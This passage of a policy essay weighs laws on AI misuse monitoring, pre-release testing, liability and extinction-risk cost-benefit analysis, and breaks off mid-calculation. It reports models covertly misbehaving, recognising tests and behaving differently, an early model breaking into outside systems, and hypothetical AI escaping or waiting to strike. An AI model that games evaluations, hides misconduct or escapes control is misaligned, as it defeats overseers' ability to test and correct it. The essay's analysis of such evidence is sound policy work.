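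Monitoring ended the campaign and let victims respond, but it did not stop the first break-ins. Closing an account is a mild setback for a government's hackers, who can open another or use another company's model, and prosecution is unlikely. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had left out technical details, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would have let others check the story or look for the same group in their own networks. If the law had required Anthropic to report those details to a public authority, other defenders could have used them that autumn.

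### Why most alerts are false

Harmful use is rare, which makes it hard to find even with a good filter. Suppose 1,000 out of 100 million chatbot conversations are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

True alerts: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

False alerts: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, checking them all takes about 8,400 hours. That would occupy roughly five full-time reviewers if the 100 million conversations cover a year, but more than 1,000 if they cover a day.

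Amazon told The Star that its scans for child sexual abuse material deliberately use an over-inclusive threshold, which produces a high percentage of false positives (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). That choice is understandable, since missing a real image is worse than reporting an innocent one. But nobody checked the results, so the scans produced over a million reports that gave police nothing to act on.

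Investigators can find misuse with far fewer false leads if they look at accounts rather than individual conversations. Suppose there are 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and 50 of those accounts produce all the harmful conversations. If investigators look only at accounts with three or more alerts, they will almost certainly catch all 50 harmful accounts. If false alarms fall at random, they will also flag only about six innocent ones. This is roughly why GTG-1002 was easier to spot as a set of accounts than as a stream of requests.

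The real number of innocent accounts would be higher, because false alarms are not random. A crime novelist or a security researcher will set off the filter repeatedly. A bigger problem is that the method only catches repeat offenders. Fraud rings come back because they need many victims. Someone who wants help with one difficult step in making a pathogen might ask once, from a new account, and would look no different from the 100,000 false alarms. For that kind of misuse, a developer has to rely on the model refusing or on a filter that blocks the answer before the user sees it.

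### Privacy, cooperation and copies nobody can see

Each false alert may lead a stranger to read a private conversation. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and crimes committed against them, and some will stop if they think the police might read what they write. Account investigations add to the loss of privacy, because a company can examine earlier requests only if it has kept them. Anthropic found its models' 2026 break-ins by searching months-old records of its own tests. Keeping customers' conversations for that long would be much more intrusive.

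Checking identities has drawbacks too. A journalist or a dissident may have good reason not to hand over a passport, and stored passports attract thieves. The FBI recorded $1.3 billion in losses from breaches of personal data in 2025, more than the losses from all its AI-related complaints. A legislator could limit the damage by requiring identity checks only for the riskiest abilities, setting a date for deleting records, and letting staff read a conversation only after several alerts, though each of these limits would also let some offenders through.

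Nearly all of this depends on the developer's cooperation. The developer decides how sensitive the filter is, how many investigators to hire and what to tell anyone else. It gains little from finding unknown misuse, which may bring bad publicity and lawsuits. Five companies sent more than three quarters of the reports that NCMEC received from industry in 2025, which probably reflects who looks for abuse rather than where it happens. A law could require reporting, but it would also need inspectors, because a company that doesn't look for misuse has nothing to report.

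Developers can't monitor copies of a model that run on other people's computers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without an account, a log or a filter, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Platforms can still take down what the model produces, and police can still arrest the person using it, but screening, account investigation and customer checks are no longer possible. A monitoring law could therefore push the most determined offenders from monitored services to downloaded models.

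The IWF works only on abuse that is already happening, but it asks for more than better detection. When it released figures in 2026, its head of policy backed binding legislation that would make companies develop safer models, Free Press Journal reports. Savanta polling cited by Henrys found that 78% of British adults want companies to test for harms before their products reach the market.

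## What can law before release prevent that action after release cannot?

Testing products before they reach the market is only one way to make companies careful. The law can also wait until somebody is hurt and then make whoever caused the harm pay for it. Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four questions for choosing between the two. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked:

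1. Who knows more about the risk, the state or the people who create it?
2. Could those people pay for the harm?
3. Would anybody sue them?
4. What would each system cost to run?

He concluded that lawsuits are appropriate for most ordinary accidents, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules. He was not writing about AI, but the answers to his questions are quite different for fraud and extinction.

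### Fraud and extinction under the four questions

With fraud, the answers to the first and last questions favour waiting. No regulator can tell in advance which of a chatbot's millions of users will cheat somebody. Checking all of them would burden many honest people, while an investigation costs nothing until there is a crime to investigate.

Fraudsters often work abroad under false names and spend what they steal, so few victims can sue them and fewer still collect. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) discusses two remedies for offenders who cannot pay: imprisoning them, or making somebody with control over them pay, as employers do for harm caused by their staff. The second remedy might apply to an AI company that ignored an obvious fraud ring. Action after the fact therefore relies more on police and platforms than on lawsuits. It can still work, because the victims are alive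 to complain and a conviction may deter other offenders.

Nobody could win damages after an existential catastrophe. Extinction would leave no court, no claimant and no defendant able to pay. A permanent tyranny might have courts, but they could not rule against whoever held power. The threat of prison fails for the same reason.

Deterrence weakens well before that point. Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. In its model, the socially best level of spending on care, x, minimises x + p(x)h, where h is the harm and p(x) is its probability at that level of care. A company whose assets, y, are smaller than h can lose only y, so it minimises x + p(x)y and spends too little on care.

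Suppose $1 billion of safety work would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The work would save society $5 billion on average, five times its cost. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so the work would save it only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, a quarter of its cost. A negligence rule, under which careful companies owe nothing, would help a little. But skipping the work would still cost this developer only 1% of $50 billion on average, or $500 million, which is half the cost of doing it.

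Developers would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason for care, but that reason may not be enough without a legal threat. Each developer's own life is a tiny part of the loss, and a developer who expects a rival to build the system anyway may see little to gain from stopping. People also disagree enormously about the probability of extinction, so an executive who puts it at one in 10,000 could run the risk in good faith.

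Insurance can extend liability to somewhat larger losses. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI harms seen so far, but not catastrophes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) takes nuclear power as a model for handling disasters that are very large but still insurable. Companies have little reason to buy enough cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover pays for protection against $90,000 of losses they would never have had to bear. Governments can make cover compulsory, but this encourages care only if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and set premiums accordingly.

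Courts could also punish near misses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that when an AI system does modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the developer should pay extra damages for the risk it took. The developer would then pay before an extinction, while people are still alive to collect the damages. But the proposal works only if a near miss comes first, and a system that waited to act against humans until it could win would not cause one.

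The answers to Shavell's first and fourth questions count against law before release, even when the risk is extinction. On the first, developers know their models better than officials do, and *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a second paper by Shavell from 1983, shows that regulation can go wrong for this reason. On the fourth, regulation is expensive because regulators check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, whereas courts examine a company's conduct only after harm (Shavell 2012). If the catastrophe is unlikely, most of those checks will concern models that would have been harmless.

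These are reasons to design the law carefully rather than rely on lawsuits that could never take place. Where officials know less than developers, they should require evidence rather than prescribe engineering. There are also few frontier developers, so checking all of them costs far less than checking everyone who uses a chatbot.

Shavell considers a charge equal to the expected harm as another way to address the judgment-proof problem. For a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the charge would be $10 billion, which the developer in the example could pay. But someone has to estimate the probability, and published estimates for AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 200.

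### Open-weight models cannot be recalled

Publishing a model's parameters is also irreversible, and developers do it every month. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the developer can no longer recall the copies, monitor them, or strengthen their safeguards as people find weaknesses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) borrows the idea of a legal duty to patch flaws from cybersecurity, but a developer could not fulfill that duty for copies that others have already downloaded.

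The case for acting before release is therefore clearest for open-weight models. But many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and a US or EU law may not bind them. The effect of such a law depends partly on how soon open models match the capabilities of restricted ones. Several organisations estimated that lag in 2026.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
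|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability, averaged since January | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 on attacks against practice networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2's overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, matched GLM-5.2 overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Its six-month gap is the time between those two releases. On hacking alone, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, as AISI did, which gives a four-month gap.

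AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed. It warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026, and that its results cover only hacking, so they are not an estimate for biology. The general figure may also be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. The next notable open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

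Suppose a law makes American developers keep a dangerous hacking ability off the market for a year, but an open model from another country has it after six months. For the second six months, the law gives little protection because criminals can use the open model. It may even do some harm if defenders are still waiting for the better closed model.

The first six months still matter. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. They will need to be quick, because a model can turn a published repair into an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox security fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack, before users had received the update. Hospitals and small firms install repairs much more slowly than that. In biology, a few months is very little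 time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

The lag matters differently for loss of control. The system most likely to escape control is presumably the most capable one, which for now is a closed model from a developer that a national law can usually reach. Making that developer careful prevents the first disaster, but a company outside the law could cause the same disaster half a year later unless the careful developer has by then worked out how to build such a system safely and the others adopt the method. A lasting reduction in extinction risk therefore requires agreement between countries, or at least imitation.

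Restricting open models also limits what defenders can use. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Delangue could be right about some of a model's abilities and Papadatos about others. A legislator could require developers to offer a model on their own servers for some months before publishing its parameters. This would delay the public's access to the parameters but let everyone see how people misuse the model first.

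### What tests before release can find

A law that requires testing can be no more effective than the tests, which come in two main kinds. Capability tests measure what a model can do at its best, while propensity tests measure what it tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave.

AISI's work on hacking is a good example of capability testing. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that take a specialist more than ten years to learn. It also ran each model ten times against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

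If a model completes the attack, it plainly has the ability, at least against a network that nobody is defending. Failure is much harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it too little computing time, poor instructions or the wrong tools. AISI says it made no special effort to maximize the performance of the open models it tested, and so probably underestimated them slightly.

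Running a test only a few times adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 failures in a row. Rare behaviour is even harder to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a thousand test runs would have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but 100 million conversations with the public would produce it about 100 times.

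A propensity test can also fail because the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Car regulators faced a similar problem in 2015, when it emerged that Volkswagen engineers had programmed diesel cars to run cleanly only under test conditions. A language model can detect a test without being programmed to, from an implausible story or an unusually tidy set of files.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published the results of an attempt to train models not to misbehave covertly. They taught two OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions across the tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that models misbehave less when they believe this. An unknown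 share of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

By early 2026 the problem was serious enough to stop an assessment. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in early versions, but declined to give a formal verdict because the model so often mentioned that it was probably being tested. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems that January. A model can also mislead testers by wrongly believing it is in a test, as when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computers partly because it took them for a simulation.

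Even a perfect test covers only the model the testers had. Customers may later connect it to their email, give it permission to spend money, or run hundreds of copies together. The World Internet Conference observes that risks now arise from tools and working processes as well as from a model's own answers. A law could require new tests when the developer adds major abilities, but customers build many of these combinations without telling the developer.

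### Safety cases and outside audit

Some proposals would require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A list of test results alone doesn't make that argument. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988 killed 167 people. The company has to show why the system is safe, instead of officials having to show that it is dangerous. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building superintelligence, proposes that the law treat AI that could escape control as "abnormally dangerous" unless its developer has made such a case.

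A developer could argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try. Capability tests support the first argument, but developers lose that argument as models improve. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models went from apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025, and they now beat specialists with doctorates at solving problems in laboratory work. Developers of the most capable models will have to rely more on the other two arguments. The argument that a model wouldn't try depends on propensity tests, which are the tests a model can recognize, so the evidence gets weaker as models become more dangerous.

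That makes the argument about safeguards the most promising. Testers can assume that the model is hostile, have people or other models attack the safeguards as hard as they can, and see which attacks succeed. Safeguards don't work any better when a model recognises the test, though a hostile model might hold back its best attack.

Outside auditors have no product to sell, and they can rerun tests, question staff and look for evidence that the developer left out of its safety case. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it found weak steps in the reasoning that the company had missed. But auditors depend on the developer for access, and if the developer also chooses and pays them, they have a reason to avoid challenging it. Public auditors avoid that conflict but need skills that few governments have. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most were better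 prepared in their institutions than in technical evaluation or in checking that companies comply.

A good test can also come too late to affect a release. AISI announced that it would test Kimi K3 once the developer had published the parameters. When AISI and CAISI tested the model, its safeguards didn't block work on attacks. This finding was useful to defenders, but the model had already been released.

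### Is release the right moment?

A model can do harm before its release, as July's attack on Hugging Face showed, so a duty that begins at release can come too late. If AI systems ever try to escape human control, they may well do so on a developer's own network, because the newest models work there first and often have access to the company's code. Thieves could also copy a model's parameters before any release.

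Proposals to move the duty earlier differ mainly in when it would apply. A law could require a developer to notify the government before starting a very large training run. Notification needs no test, because the model doesn't yet exist. The law could also require tests at intervals during training and stronger protection of the parameters against theft. Or it could require a safety case before the first internal use, when a model would get access to the company's own systems. Apollo Research took this last approach in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which recommended rules on which people and systems may use a model inside the company, and sharing information confidentially with the government.

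Duties that apply before release create problems that a duty at release doesn't. Inspectors would see trade secrets. Researchers try out many versions of a model in a week, and a formal review of each would stop their work, including research on safety. Testing is a form of internal use, and often the most dangerous one, so a law that required tests before any use would be impossible to obey. A workable rule would probably base duties on what the model can access, with light duties for a version sealed off from the internet and heavier ones once it can run commands on real computers.

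How much the choice matters is easier to see with numbers, although these are invented. Suppose 40% of the risk arises before release, where a release law has no effect. Suppose also that the law binds the developers who create half of the remaining risk, and that testing and repairs remove half of what those developers create:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

A law that looks thorough would then remove 15% of the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, that is a reduction of 0.15 percentage points. Covering internal use equally well would raise this to 0.25 points, the same gain as making the tests and repairs about two thirds more effective. Because the tests are hard to improve, moving the duty earlier looks like the better option.

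### What it costs, and who can afford it

Running a test is cheap. One of AISI's runs against the practice network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten cost less than $1,000. Most of the expense comes from the specialists who design and interpret tests, the repairs and the wait. The best-known official estimate, in the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, covers products such as recruitment software and is a poor guide to the cost of assessing a frontier model. It put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system costing about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price.

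Developers may mind the delay most. If open models are four months behind closed ones, a one-month review uses up a quarter of a closed developer's lead. Rivals outside the law's reach avoid this delay, so developers have a reason to relocate. Legislators can reduce that incentive by setting deadlines for reviewers.

Costs that are the same for every company fall hardest on small ones. A $5 million safety programme takes 0.05% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half at one with $10 million, so critics expect such laws to protect the largest companies from competition. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites scholars who argue in reply that frontier AI will tend towards monopoly whatever the law does. This reply is weak because the open models catching up within months come from several companies, and because a market's tendency towards monopoly would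 not justify a law that strengthens it.

Exempting small developers is a better answer, but the exemption needs a measure of size that tracks danger. Computing power used in training is a common choice. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, used about an eleventh of the computing power of GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch labels its GPT-5 computing figure speculative. Even so, a threshold set just below GPT-5's computing power would have exempted a model of almost the same ability, and nobody can undo the release of its weights. Thresholds based on what a model can do would avoid this, but small developers would have to run at least some tests to learn whether they are exempt.

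Another objection is that testing creates false assurance. Officials who can't detect a danger may still certify its absence, and customers may then give a certified model more access than an untested one. If that happens often enough, the law could increase the risk. Defenders can fairly reply that developers already publish reassuring statements about their own models, and that compulsory tests with public results at least let others find the faults. This reply works only if testers disclose clearly what they didn't examine and a failed test stops a release.

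The effect of required safety tests also depends on how much passing them protects a developer in court. *Keep the Future Human* proposes shielding developers from the strictest liability if they make a good safety case. This encourages them to make one, but it also gives them more reason to make a case that is persuasive without being sound. In Shavell's model, using rules and liability together generally works better than using either alone, because each makes up for some of the other's failures. For example, a developer that has passed every required test but privately knows of a danger the tests don't cover has more reason to address that danger if it can still be sued.

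## How should a small chance of extinction be weighed against certain present harm?

Governments already spend money to protect people from unlikely dangers, for example by inspecting dams and putting guard rails on bridges. They often choose among such projects by cost-benefit analysis, which puts a price on each expected effect of a measure and compares the total with its cost. A legislator can treat the two AI bills the same way. The fraud bill is easier to price because much of its benefit is money that victims would keep. The bill on releases would slightly reduce the chance that everybody dies, so the analyst needs a price for a risk of death.

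### How governments price a small risk of death

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, describes how US agencies put a price on preventing a death. The agencies look at what people pay for a little more safety, for example by buying a bicycle helmet, or at how much extra pay workers want for risky work such as servicing a nuclear reactor. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and that sum is called the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

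Agencies also discount future benefits, usually by 3% or 7% a year. At 3%, a $100 benefit ten years from now counts as $74, and the same benefit in a century counts as $5. At 7%, the figures are $51 and about 12 cents. This favours the fraud bill, whose benefits could begin within a year or two, over a law aimed at a catastrophe late in the century.

### What Jones assumes about spending

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Stanford University economist Charles Jones applies this method to extinction. He values each life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American's share of a year's gross domestic product (GDP), about $85,000. If the danger could arrive at any time in the next 20 years, this would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year to avoid it. For comparison, the United States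 gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a death rate of about 0.3%, although Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what a person would pay to eliminate the whole risk. How much a government should spend depends on how much of the risk its money removes, which Jones has to assume. In his main example, the chance of extinction over the next ten years is 1%. Half of that risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a full year's GDP on AI safety would remove half of the rest, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. He doesn't take these figures from any actual law or research programme.

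With these assumptions, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%. In most of the runs where spending nothing was best, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1% and everything else stays as in the main example, the best amount to spend is zero.

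However, the draft's arithmetic seems too favourable to spending. Jones values eliminating the removable half of the risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The model appears to count the benefits of ten years' spending against the cost of one. On the same assumptions, the spending fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in his model, would return only about 40 cents each.

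After this correction, with the other assumptions unchanged, some spending would still pass the test if the chance of extinction over the decade were above roughly 2.4%. A lower risk would be enough if the spending were more effective than Jones assumed. In the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version, Jones keeps the figure of 1% of GDP but writes that this much "can be justified" in most scenarios, whereas the draft called it optimal.

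### The case without future generations

Many people who worry about extinction are longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well. Their best-known argument is that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't use this argument, because it would justify almost any sacrifice by the living for a minute reduction in the risk. A government that acted on it might have to cut pensions and medical care and pay for sealed underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would soon remove that government from office.

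They argue that governments should do much more about catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of about 9 billion, the calculation runs as follows:

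- Each American's risk of death falls by five ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
- Among 330 million Americans, this saves about 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and counts for 7% less each year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the package is worth its cost for them alone. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious figures. With their preferred risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the Department of Transportation's value of $11.8 million per statistical life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

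The argument that the living have enough at stake is persuasive, but the 0.1-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge number of worlds like ours in 2025 and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They have firmer support for the pandemic measures. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, so those measures could pay for themselves without ever preventing anything worse. Shulman and Thornley have no comparable record for AI. The AI items also make up at most $10 billion of the package's roughly $320 billion. They fund research on safety and governance and don't include a duty to test models before release.

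### Extinction risk against faster growth

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider whether humanity should build it. They imagine a planner who chooses between two futures on everyone's behalf. In one, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over all important decisions, which may kill everyone immediately but otherwise raises growth to as much as 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner assume that such growth is impossible without a takeover, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back.

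How much risk the planner accepts depends mainly on risk aversion, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra wealth stops improving people's lives. If future benefits are discounted at 3% a year, a planner with risk aversion of 1 should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below about 45%. The limit falls to 0.28% with risk aversion of 1.5 and to about 0.001% with risk aversion of 2.

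The limits are so far apart because risk aversion above 1 puts a ceiling on how good life can get. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the value of consuming C times the minimum needed to survive is 2 − 2/√C. Someone at 100 times the minimum scores 1.8 and someone at 10,000 times scores 1.98, and no amount of consumption brings the score to 2. A rich society already has most of what wealth can give it, so it has little reason to gamble its existence for more. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, and going from 100 to 10,000 times the minimum doubles the score. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1.

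They also calculate that, even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would be willing to give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Like Jones's $100,000, this figure assumes the danger is removed completely. No bill before a legislature could do that, so the figure shows that the stakes are high but not what any particular law is worth.

### What $10 billion would have to buy

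The two bills are easier to compare with round numbers. The following example is illustrative. The United States has about 340 million people, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. Suppose the bill on releases costs developers and the government $10 billion a year. It breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction each year by

$10 billion ÷ $3,400 trillion ≈ 3 in a million.

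The law returns 34 times its cost if it achieves an absolute risk reduction of 1 in 10,000 a year, but only about 3% of its cost if the reduction is 1 in 10 million. When put on the same scale, the assumptions of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley differ widely on how much risk reduction money can buy.

| Reduction bought by $10 billion | Where the figure comes from | Value of the American lives saved |
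|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Illustration | $0.34 billion |
| 1.2 in a million | Jones's main example, first dollars spent | About $4 billion |
| 3 in a million | Break-even | $10 billion |
| 25 in a million | Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption | $85 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | Illustration | $340 billion |
| 125 in a million | Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate | $425 billion |

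The comparison is rough, because Shulman and Thornley's package also covers nuclear war and pandemics, and their catastrophe leaves some people alive. But a dollar is about 20 times as effective under their cautious assumption as under Jones's, and about 100 times as effective under their preferred one. None of these figures comes from observing the effects of a law.

Now suppose the fraud bill pays for a $1 billion monitoring programme that prevents $2 billion of fraud a year, twice its cost. To match that return, the bill on releases has to reduce the annual chance of extinction by about 6 in a million. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, or roughly 10% over a century, the law has to remove 0.6% of it. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the law has to remove 6%. The 15% reduction in the earlier illustration would be enough in both cases, but a law that developers can satisfy with paperwork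 would remove too little risk in either case.

The $2 billion is also a guess. It is more than twice the losses that the FBI linked to AI in 2025, so the programme would have to stop a lot of fraud that nobody currently records as involving AI. Economists might not count all $2 billion as a loss to society, because the fraudster gains what the victim loses, although few legislators would give the fraudster's gain any weight. But a legislature could measure what the programme achieves by starting it in some states before others and comparing the losses, whereas it can't test measures against extinction this way.

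Under cost-benefit analysis, lawmakers should pass both bills if each returns more than it costs. The ranking matters only for the order of the hearings and when money is short. Many people find it hard to accept that, under this method, a near-certain saving of $2 billion is no better than a tiny chance of preventing something vast. A law that lowers the risk by 1 in 10,000 a year has about a 1-in-500 chance of ever preventing an extinction in 20 years, so it will almost certainly look like wasted money. Most fire insurance does too, but people buy it because they couldn't bear the loss. Still, someone who loses their savings this year has a real claim on the legislature, and it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before asking them to wait for the sake of a 1-in-500 chance.

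### When tiny probabilities decide everything

If an analyst counts only living Americans, a proposal must reduce the risk of extinction by at least 3 in a million to break even. This limits how far-fetched a proposal can be, since a reduction of 1 in 10 million fails however frightening the scenario. If the analyst also counts 1,000 future people for each living American, the break-even point falls to 3 in a billion. Almost anyone with a theory can claim a reduction that small, so the test no longer excludes far-fetched proposals.

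The same thing happens in Growiec and Prettner's model when the planner is very patient. In one version, the chance of extinction never exceeds about one in a million a year. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up about 1% of consumption every year to remove that risk. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the planner would give up 78%. A government that followed this advice would spend most of its citizens' income to remove a risk that nobody can distinguish from zero.

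A law might make things worse, for example by giving people false confidence in a model that passed its tests. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that the bill lowers the risk by 10 in a million and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only 2 in a million, and the bill no longer breaks even. With reductions this small, being fairly sure that the law lowers the risk matters more than another estimate of how likely extinction is. Supporters of the bill should therefore have to explain which accident a test would catch and what the developer would then have to do.

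### Is extinction just a very large number of deaths?

The $10 million figure comes from people who faced small risks to themselves and expected everyone else to go on living. It doesn't mean that a person would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, since few people have that much. This is less of a problem for the bill on releases, because a reduction of 1 in 10,000 is the kind of change the figure was designed to price. It is a bigger problem when Jones multiplies $10 million by 1% and gets more than a year's income, or when Growiec and Prettner calculate that people would give up nearly everything.

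Extinction also differs from 340 million separate deaths. Someone who dies in a car crash may leave children, so part of what they cared about survives. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may accept risks to their own lives more readily than humanity should accept a risk to everyone, because having children offers some protection against individual death but none against extinction. This would make extinction worse than the sum of the deaths, though they can't say by how much. They also admit that using individual behaviour to measure humanity's attitude to extinction is "uncharted territory".

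Some existential catastrophes would kill few people. Vredenburgh argues that a world in which AI systems took most of the resources, leaving people with very poor lives, could be as bad as extinction. The value of a statistical life doesn't measure how bad such a world, or a permanent tyranny, would be.

The calculation also leaves out about 8 billion people in other countries. Valuing them equally would lower the break-even point about 24-fold, to roughly 1 in 8 million. Shulman and Thornley point out that the Biden administration counted harm to foreigners when it put a price on carbon emissions, so there is precedent in American policy. A legislator who answers to American voters may still prefer the narrower count, and the case shouldn't rest on the wider count if the narrower one is enough.

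### What caution costs

A law on releases may also delay benefits. Shulman and Thornley concede that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new medicines and longer lives. If AI-designed treatments would save 12,000 Americans a year, 1,000 people would die because of a one-month delay. If the legislature values lives saved from extinction at $10 million each, it has to value these lives at $10 million too, which adds $10 billion to the cost of the bill in the example. That doubles the bill's cost and raises its break-even point to about 6 in a million.

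The harm from delay depends on what the law slows down. A review that holds back only a model's ability to attack computer networks needn't delay a drug. Jones, in a 2024 paper on growth and existential risk, found that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it reduced ordinary mortality, so the medical benefits could outweigh the danger in some cases. But those benefits are no easier to predict than the danger, and an estimate of 12,000 lives deserves as much suspicion as an estimate of 10 in a million.

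Delay doesn't make AI safer by itself. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means people use each dangerous model for longer before the research is finished, so there are more chances for something to go wrong. A month's delay therefore helps if researchers learn enough during it, and may do harm if they are only waiting for approval.

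Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, also finds that computing power for safety research can be diverted from serving customers without delaying stronger models. In his main scenario, customers give up about two months' worth of normal use over 18 months of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures are assumptions about an imagined laboratory, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. For a legislator, requiring more safety work is a different policy from slowing development and has different drawbacks.

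### A less careful rival

Critics of the bill on releases worry most about a delay that lets somebody else get ahead. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds the most powerful AI first, and a careless rival abroad has a 3% chance. The careful developer is 80% likely to win. The overall risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%.

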